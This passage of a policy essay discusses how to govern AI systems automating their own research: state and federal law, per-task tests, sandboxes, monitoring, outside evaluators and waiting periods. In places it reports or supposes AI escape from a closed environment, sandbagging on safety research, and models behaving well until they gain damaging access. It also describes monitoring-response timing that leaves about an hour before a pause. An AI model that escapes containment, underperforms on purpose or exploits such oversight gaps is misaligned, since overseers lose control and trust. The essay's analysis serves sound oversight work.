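If Anthropic decided that it had crossed the threshold, it could continue. But it would have to get an external review of any risk report on the models concerned if the public version left out information outsiders needed to judge the risk. Anthropic therefore decides when this review becomes compulsory, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one at any time.

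A strict cutoff at double speed is also arbitrary, because a company at 1.9 times the speed faces nearly the same risks as one at 2.1 times. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. With those in place, it would matter less whether a company had reached 1.9 or 2 times the speed.

### What the law requires for internal use

Current US state law requires companies to report on the risks of using models internally, but not to pass a test before that use begins. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires them to send summaries to the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A model could do a great deal of research between two summaries. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

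The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would extend this approach nationwide, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. It would also add an emergency shutdown power and permanently override state rules. On a first reading, thezvi found no requirement to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal models, where the risk is that a model might get around oversight. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That definition fits a cyberattack better than a model that slightly distorts its successor's training data, because any harm from the distortion would come later and through a different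 system.

### Matching the test to the work

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and before internal use. The main objection, suggested by the Opus 4.6 case, is that some of the best evidence about a model comes from its work. A company has to let a model do some research to learn how it behaves as a researcher.

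The proposal becomes more workable if it applies to particular kinds of work. Krystal Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations are a better basis for rules than models alone, because the same model could fix a chart in the morning and choose its successor's training data in the afternoon. Work is riskier if it shapes a later model, and riskier still if nobody checks it before it takes effect. This suggests different tests for different permissions:

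| Work that the company wants to hand over | What it should test first |
|---|---|
| Writing code that people review | How many planted faults the reviewers catch at the expected workload |
| Running experiments in a closed environment | Whether the model tries to get out, and whether it reports failed experiments |
| Doing safety research | Whether it works as hard as on ordinary research of similar difficulty |
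| Writing or grading a successor's training data | How small models trained with its help differ from models trained without it |
| Designing a successor's safety tests or choosing which version to keep | Whether it notices faults that people have planted in the candidates |

The last two rows need the most caution, because a mistake there can affect every later model. The tests can't rule out a problem that nobody thought to plant or measure, so people should still make the final decision even if the model does well.

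### Closed environments and gradual access

Some of these tests need an environment where a failure does little damage. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack to secure such environments. OpenAI now isolates code that models write, and has designed its networks so that a single breach should not give a model internet access. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and safety work was due to move to the new environments first.

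OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run with tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could have about an hour before the work is paused, roughly the time one of OpenAI's agents needed to escape a closed environment during the NanoGPT speedrun. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

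The main weakness of a closed environment is that making it safer can make it less realistic. A model with no real passwords can't misuse them, so closed environments are better for measuring dangerous skills than for predicting how a model will behave with real access.

Expanding access gradually can provide some of the missing evidence. A company could start with a few users and tasks that are easy to undo, then add permissions as the model's record grows. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved while only a limited group was using it, so OpenAI could pause access before more people got it.

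A model might behave well until it receives the access it needs to do serious damage. Gradual access can't rule this out, though it limits the harm in the meantime. Gradual access also takes time. If a company requires 300 clean tasks at each of four stages, and its staff can carefully review 20 a day, each stage takes 15 days and the model gets full access after 60. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training about one or two months apart, so the next model might arrive before the current one had passed the last stage. The company would then be tempted to skip stages, especially if the new model looked like a small improvement on the old one.

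### Who checks the company?

A company that sets its own tests has a commercial interest in passing them. *OpenAI's red line* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator, although outside groups had tested the model's biological and cybersecurity skills. METR has since narrowed this gap by examining GPT-5.6 Sol's research ability in June.

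In September, Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon followed, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei now wants the law to require such evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Evaluators already inside the company could start work as soon as a model finished training, without first negotiating access.

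Companies may not give evaluators enough access. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they are already falling short of the access promised, because even a company with good intentions wants to protect its intellectual property. There are also few organisations that both the companies and the public trust with this work. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses METR's "monopoly on trust" and the need for legislation to make evaluation arrangements last. If an evaluator could report serious concerns directly to a regulator, the company's permission to publish would matter less.

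Mandatory reporting would give regulators information even where no evaluator is present. Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work whether AI progress is fast or slow. They find that no leading company systematically reports how much research it has automated, how much computing power it gives to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that developers should quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research.

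Companies can write risk reports that satisfy the rules but reveal little. In his essay on Amodei's proposals, thezvi says he can't see how to specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions. Reports would be harder to game if they included figures that an auditor could check against the company's logs, such as the share of computing power used by AI-directed experiments.

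Legal penalties for false statements would also help. Anthropic admitted in a securities filing that it might miss an acceleration. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk that one in an ordinary safety report may not.

### Waiting periods

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the automation loop from running out of control while people study each model.

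A 14-day wait is long enough for one of METR's time-horizon measurements but much too short for the 52-day review of the risk report. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have allowed both. It would also limit how quickly one generation of models could speed up the next, because a completed model couldn't start work on a successor until the wait ended. Companies could weaken this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model and arguing that it wasn't a new one, so the rule would need to define clearly what counts as a new frontier model.

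Waiting for tests may delay research less than the length of the wait suggests, since older models can continue the work. If the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait loses about 1.4 days of progress and a 90-day wait loses about nine. The loss would be larger if each new model were a much better researcher than the last, but testers would also need the time most in that case.

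Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to the 14 days. The company also decides what counts as safety research, although better training methods often serve both safety and capabilities. A law would not fix the second problem unless regulators defined the exemption narrowly. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down, and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. An agency would be less open to this abuse if it had to publish its reasons for each extension and companies could challenge its decisions in court.

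A waiting rule in one country could also give companies elsewhere an advantage. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them.

Anthropic has separately delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this a substantial concession, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But according to UA.News, he acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and will offset some of the delay.

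The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it well. According to UA.News, the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could check the dates and report whether the company had met its safety goals before it resumed.
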